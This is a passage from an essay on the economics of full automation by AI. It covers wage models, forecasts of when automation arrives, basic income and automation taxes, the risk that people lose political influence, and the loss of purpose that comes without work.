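Restrepo's most hopeful result is that average wages would be higher with AGI than before it. To prove this, he imagines a group of workers who move to a zone without AGI and produce exactly as they did in the past. If they could produce more there than they add to the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output. In a competitive economy that already uses its resources efficiently, no such move can raise output, so average pay outside the zone must be at least as high as before AGI.

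The proof requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. People in the zone would also need land, energy and minerals, and would have to outbid AI firms for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, but expects AGI to increase the supply of land and energy. He adds that the combined total of wages and returns on land and other scarce resources would still rise, but a rise in that total doesn't help a worker who owns no land.

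Thompson and colleagues doubt that full automation would benefit workers, even in an economy with plenty of resources. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no compute. But today's workers already have computers that do part of the work and make the rest more valuable, and full automation could take that gain away.

Korinek and Suh model how large the loss might be. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do more demanding tasks over time. At first automation raises wages, because plentiful machines take over some tasks and scarce workers concentrate on the others. Later, wages fall as workers crowd into a shrinking set of tasks, until an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra machine. In one example with ten units of capital per worker, wages climb until machines do about 80% of tasks and soon afterward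 drop by about 85%. After full automation, the wage is exactly what it was with no automation. Restrepo compares wages before automation with wages after full automation, whereas Korinek and Suh's "collapse" is the fall from the peak in between, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

Investment can delay the fall, because more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race between automation and investment:

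| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with some always left to people | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

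Fixed resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add minerals that account for a tenth of production to their model, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. After about 25 years, labor is no longer scarcer than capital, although machines still can't do every task. But if AI speeds up technological progress enough by automating research, wages can grow again after a collapse, though Korinek and Suh expect fixed resources to eventually limit that growth.

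How wages change during the transition matters to an individual worker as much as the average wage does. In Restrepo's model, wages adjust gradually if the supply of compute limits automation. But if AI's capabilities are the limit, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when a new system can do the last task that required the worker's skill.

### Work that people want a human to do

All these ceilings assume that some amount of compute can replace the worker. Thompson and colleagues object that this makes little sense for athletes, since spectators pay to see human struggle and achievement. Chess computers have beaten the best players for decades, yet people still pay to watch grandmasters. Restrepo answers that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch, and that few parents would refuse a sick child the best medical care because a machine provided it. His answer is convincing for medicine,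 where patients mainly want to get well, but not for sport, where spectators pay to watch people perform.

The total pay this demand could support depends on how much people spend on it. Suppose that total pay is 60 in an economy of 100, and that full automation raises output to 1,000. If buyers spend 10% of their income on work that only people can do, and all of it goes to the workers, total pay rises to 100. If they spend 5%, it falls to 50. In both cases total pay then grows with the economy, and the labor share does not fall to zero. But the money may be very unevenly spread, because millions of spectators can watch the same few athletes. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) shows that total labor income can also shrink while pay in the surviving jobs holds steady or rises. Horses also kept this kind of work, in racing and riding, but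 it employed far fewer of them than the work they lost.

Societies could also reserve jobs for people by law or custom. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough of them, labor stays scarce and wages keep growing even when machines could do everything. In their simulation, a government that slows automation to maximize wage growth prevents wages from collapsing, but output is eventually a tiny fraction of what it could have been. Such limits may also be hard to maintain. For example, defendants would have good reason to demand AI judges if they proved fairer than human ones.

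### When full automation might come

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called "high-level machine intelligence". Others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, which it called "full automation of labor".

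| | 50% chance, 2022 survey | 50% chance, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (all tasks) | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor (all occupations) | 2164 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap is puzzling because occupations consist of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date for occupations to the time businesses would need to adopt the technology, but both questions told respondents to consider "feasibility, not adoption." Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. One possible reason is that the question about occupations followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may bring obstacles to mind that the phrase "every task" does not.

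Wording had a large effect elsewhere in the survey too. Researchers asked to name the year by which machine intelligence would have a given probability of arriving put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by fixed years put it 34 years away. The dates are therefore rough, and we can't tell from the inconsistency which of the two milestones respondents misjudged.

The 2023 survey was still the latest large one of its kind in early 2026. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That result concerns policy and does not update either date.

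Other recent forecasts give much earlier dates but cover a narrower range of work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They are a small group of forecasters, and AI research is only one occupation. Most of Anthropic's staff think AI will be able to do at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030, according to Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*. Only 5% of American workers think the same about their own jobs. Anthropic's employees know the newest systems well, but their own work may be unusually easy to automate.

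Workers could feel large effects long before any of these forecasts of full automation come true. Korinek, Jones and colleagues modeled the period to 2030 for Anthropic in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026). In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. In their modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by 0.1 percentage points.

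## Income, influence and purpose without work

If most people's labor lost its value, they would lose their wages. They might also lose influence, because employers and governments would no longer need them, and many would lose the sense of purpose that a job gives. A remedy for one of these losses can leave the others untouched. For example, a citizen of a rich oil monarchy may live comfortably on state benefits but be unable to vote the government out, while an unemployed person in a democracy can still vote but may have little money or sense of purpose.

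### Replacing wages with transfers

The best-known remedy for lost wages is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped fund, tested a similar payment on 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. Each month for three years, it gave $1,000 to 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and $50 to the others. In the revised version of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Eva Vivalt and colleagues report that the larger payment reduced labor market participation by 3.9 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. Recipients' income from other sources fell by roughly $2,000 a year, far less than the extra $11,400 they received.

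The trial shows how people respond to extra money when they can still find jobs. A thousand recipients spread over two states were too few to affect local wages or prices. They knew the payments would end, and the money came from outside donors. In a world without jobs, it would not matter whether a basic income discouraged work. The payment would have to cover all of a person's living costs indefinitely, and somebody would have to fund it.

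In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed that the United States tax large companies at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, and privately held land at the same rate, payable in cash. Every adult would receive an equal part of the proceeds. He estimated that within a decade each of 250 million adults would receive about $13,500 a year, or about $3.4 trillion in total.

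Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested a voluntary alternative in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. In one illustrative schedule, a firm gives away nothing until its annual profit reaches 0.1% of world output. It then gives 1% of the profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of the profit between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a firm that made a $2 trillion profit would owe $209 billion.

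| | Altman's tax | Windfall Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | All large companies and private landowners | AI companies that have signed |
| When | Every year | Only after profits reach an extreme level |
| Who benefits | American adults | Potentially people anywhere |

The Windfall Clause would fail if competition kept every AI developer's profits below its threshold. Workers could then lose their wages while the gains went to landowners and companies that use AI. Altman's tax would still collect money in that case, but it would help only Americans, whereas the Windfall Clause could help people in countries that have no AI companies to tax.

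Higher tax revenue might not be enough either. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models European welfare states, which use taxes to pay for services that need many workers, such as teaching and care. In the model, automation can raise both output and tax revenue without easing pressure on the budget, depending on how far governments expand those services as the economy grows. Under full automation, machines could provide the services too, so this is mainly a problem for the transition.

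### Taxing automation

Bill Gates suggested in a 2017 interview that governments should tax a robot at about the same level as the worker it replaces. He wanted the money to fund jobs such as teaching and caring for the elderly, and he was willing to let the tax slow automation. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, objected that many other technologies also save labor, and that taxing robots would leave less output to share.

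The strength of this objection depends on how the tax system already treats labor. Suppose a worker costs an employer $50,000 a year, including $10,000 in tax, and an untaxed machine could do the job for $42,000. The employer would buy the machine, even though it costs more than the $40,000 the worker takes home. If the machine were also taxed $10,000, the employer would keep the worker, but would still buy a machine that cost $35,000 before tax. Acemoglu and colleagues argued in 2020 that the US tax system is biased against labor in this way and has caused too much automation. A government could also remove the bias by taxing wages less, but it would have to replace the lost revenue.

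*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives a reason to tax automation even without such a bias. When a firm replaces workers, it keeps the whole cost saving, but the workers then spend less, and most of the lost sales fall on other firms.

Suppose a firm pays a worker $100 for a task that AI can do for $30, so automating it saves $70. The displaced worker makes up $30 of the lost pay from a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the other $70 on products from the firm's industry, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If the industry has ten equal firms, the one that automated bears only $3.50 of that loss.

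Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also assume that each further task is harder to hand over to AI. In this example, each firm keeps automating until the cost of fitting AI into the next task reaches $66.50. If the ten firms decided together, they would stop at $35. Acting separately, they automate nearly twice as much as would maximize their joint profits, which leaves both workers and owners worse off. Firms that understand this still automate too much, because any firm that held back would still lose sales when its competitors automated. A tax of $31.50 per automated task, equal to the loss that the task causes the other nine firms, would make each firm stop at $35.

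A basic income does not solve this problem. It raises sales by the same amount however much a firm automates, so it doesn't change the firm's decision. A tax on profits doesn't either, because the choice that earns the most before tax also earns the most after it. Payments to displaced workers do help, because they reduce the $35 loss. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, firms would instead automate too little.

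The basic model makes the strong assumption that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spend some, the problem shrinks but usually doesn't disappear. The model also measures welfare in dollars, so it understates what consumers gain when AI makes goods cheaper. A government could prevent the loss of sales that the argument depends on by raising total spending whenever layoffs reduced it, as the United States did with the tax cut of 1964. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement is not yet large enough for the effect to be visible. They also warn that a country acting alone could push automation abroad.

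*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) argues against taxing AI itself. In its model, AI lowers the wages of workers it can replace, while the wages of the engineers and researchers who build it grow faster than the economy. Taxing the engineers and researchers to compensate the displaced workers can make every worker better off than before AI without slowing its adoption. If the aim is only to keep displaced workers at their old standard of living, the tax rate rises at first and later falls, because a lower rate on the engineers' and researchers' growing wages can fund the same compensation. If the aim is to share the gains equally, the rate has to keep rising.

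Jackson and Kanik's tax does no damage partly because they assume people work the same amount however heavily the government taxes them. The tax also depends on highly paid people who build AI. Under full automation, machines would do that work too, so governments would have to tax capital, land or AI itself instead.

### Job displacement as a safety risk in China

China treats job displacement as a matter of AI safety as well as economic policy. TC260, the committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards, published its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and version 2.0 in September 2025. The first version divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those arising from its use. SESEC, a European standards office in China, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the new version added a third category, "derivative" risks. These are wider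 effects of AI use on society, which can occur even if every system works as intended. They include disruption of labor and employment structures, according to China Daily. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers the attention to the labor market a significant change from the first version.

The framework sets out technical measures and safety guidelines, and recommends governance proportionate to the seriousness of each risk. This approach is better suited to fixing a faulty model than to addressing a fall in the demand for labor, because a standards committee can warn about unemployment but can't set taxes or pay benefits.

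### Why influence may depend on work

Transfers and taxes last only as long as a government wants to keep them, and several writers fear that governments would lose interest in keeping them. They argue that institutions serve ordinary people partly because the institutions need those people's labor and taxes. AI that could do all the work would remove that need, and votes and laws might not be enough to protect people once it was gone.

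In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, explain why employers might replace people even if they would rather not. They compare a company that refuses to use AI to a clothing maker that keeps its manual looms while competitors install industrial ones. Competition would drive such companies out of business, and people would gradually hand over more decisions to AI systems they could no longer do without.

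Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine explain in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) why governments might then neglect their citizens. Schools, roads and fair courts make people more productive, which benefits a state funded by taxes on its people much more than one funded by oil. Drago and Laine expect a government that gets its revenue from AI companies to behave like an oil state. They think the effect would be stronger with AI, since oil states still need some workers and their governments know that the oil will run out.

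*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture together, even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys its owner. Voters might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy. But companies that profit from replacing people could spend their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and the laws they won would make them richer still.

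One of those coauthors, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, discussed basic income in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He said that people with no other income could get ahead only by pressing the government to give their group more, which would make politics unstable and give governments a reason to limit their citizens' power. Duvenaud also thinks automated armies would make coups easier, because plotters would no longer have to persuade many soldiers to go along.

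*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the claim that everyone would lose influence, because people would still own the machines. Without wages, all income would go to owners of capital, and well-behaved AI could invest it for them. Some people would therefore keep a great deal of power, and the paper argues that the danger is that they would be few. This is a good objection, but it makes little difference to someone who owns no shares whether power passes to machines or to a small group of owners.

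Duvenaud doubts that even owners would be safe. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth, and he believes they ended up slightly poorer. In a comment on the paper, Barnett, who forecast falling wages, draws the opposite lesson from the same example. He argues that the aristocracy lost relative power, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off.

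*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment could lead to strikes, new governments or bans on some uses of AI while workers are still able to enforce their demands.

### Norway and the pensioners

Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil but has one of the world's highest standards of living. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine answer that Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil, and that few countries are so well governed. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. That finding is reassuring for today's established democracies. But Norway still gets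 most of its revenue from other sources and needs its people to work, so it has never faced the situation Drago and Laine fear.

Dictatorships with oil money can also produce very different results for their citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the tokens that AI models process, is therefore wrong to list Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute generous welfare in states like Oman to rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that rulers with AI surveillance and armed drones would have less reason to fear one.

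Pensioners are a harder case for the argument, because they have political influence in many democracies even though most no longer work. People of retirement age made up 26% of New Zealand's voters in 2023 but only 21% of its adults, according to The Spinoff. In Britain, Keir Starmer's popularity first collapsed after he cut pensioners' winter fuel payments. His successor Andy Burnham's first promise was to keep the "triple lock," which raises the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth or 2.5%.

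Drago and Laine would probably reply that pensioners live in a society that still depends on workers. Younger voters have parents and expect to retire themselves, and the government needs their taxes. This is true, but it doesn't explain why politicians fear the pensioners' own votes. The pensioners' example shows that elections can protect people whose labor nobody needs, as long as the elections are real. The argument about influence therefore also depends on the claim that a government with no use for its citizens would eventually stop holding honest elections or ignore the results. Automated police and armies make such a outcome easier to imagine, but no country has yet tested the claim.

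If the danger is real, the timing of government action matters. *Position* argues that governments should pass taxes on AI while they still have an incentive to. Voters could also demand shares in AI companies while their labor still gives them bargaining power. A legal right to shares would be harder to withdraw than an annual payment, though it would still depend on the courts.

### Purpose after work

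People who kept both their income and their influence could still miss having work to do. Keynes thought nobody could look forward to an age of leisure "without a dread," because people had spent too long training themselves to strive. He pointed to rich men's wives, many of whom had lost their traditional tasks and found nothing to replace them.

Unemployment harms people's mental health. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined the results of several hundred studies in 2009 and found psychological problems in 34% of unemployed people, compared with 16% of those in work. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the whole community lost its work when the factory closed around 1930. People had far more time to read, yet they borrowed about half as many library books as before. Jahoda later concluded that, besides income, a job provides a daily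 timetable, regular activity, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose and a place in society.

Unemployed people usually lose income and status at the same time as work, so studies of them cannot separate the effects of these losses. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) separated income from work in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. Some received paid work, some received cash without work, and a control group received neither. Paid work improved psychological well-being, but cash alone did not. About two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a week without pay. Few refugees in the camps had jobs, so shame at being out of work is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

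Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed people in Germany became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement. Their daily lives hardly changed, but they were no longer expected to have a job, which suggests that part of the harm of unemployment comes from lost status. If nobody were expected to work, this part might largely disappear. The harm from losing structure and useful activity, which the refugee experiment suggests, would remain.

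Some philosophers think people could replace these benefits and live better without jobs. John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that paid work gives employers too much power over people's lives and takes up too much of their time. He suggests that people could find meaning in games, which Bernard Suits defined broadly in *The Grasshopper* (1978) as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles. By this definition, someone who climbs a mountain for the challenge when they could take a cable car is playing a game. Games can help people develop skills, make friends and structure their time, even if machines play them better.

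In *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016), Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog list several benefits of work besides pay. Games can also supply some of these, such as excellence and community, but the chance to contribute to society is harder to replace. A nurse knows that patients would suffer if nobody did the job. Under full automation, patients would no longer depend on human nurses, and a hobby such as climbing would not give the nurses the same sense of being needed. Raising children and looking after friends still might, since a child wants a particular parent's attention.

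In 1996, the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a "participation income", a government payment to people who work, study, care for others or volunteer. It could give people both money and a reason to take part in such activities. But officials would have to decide which activities count, and people with no other income could hardly risk challenging their decisions.
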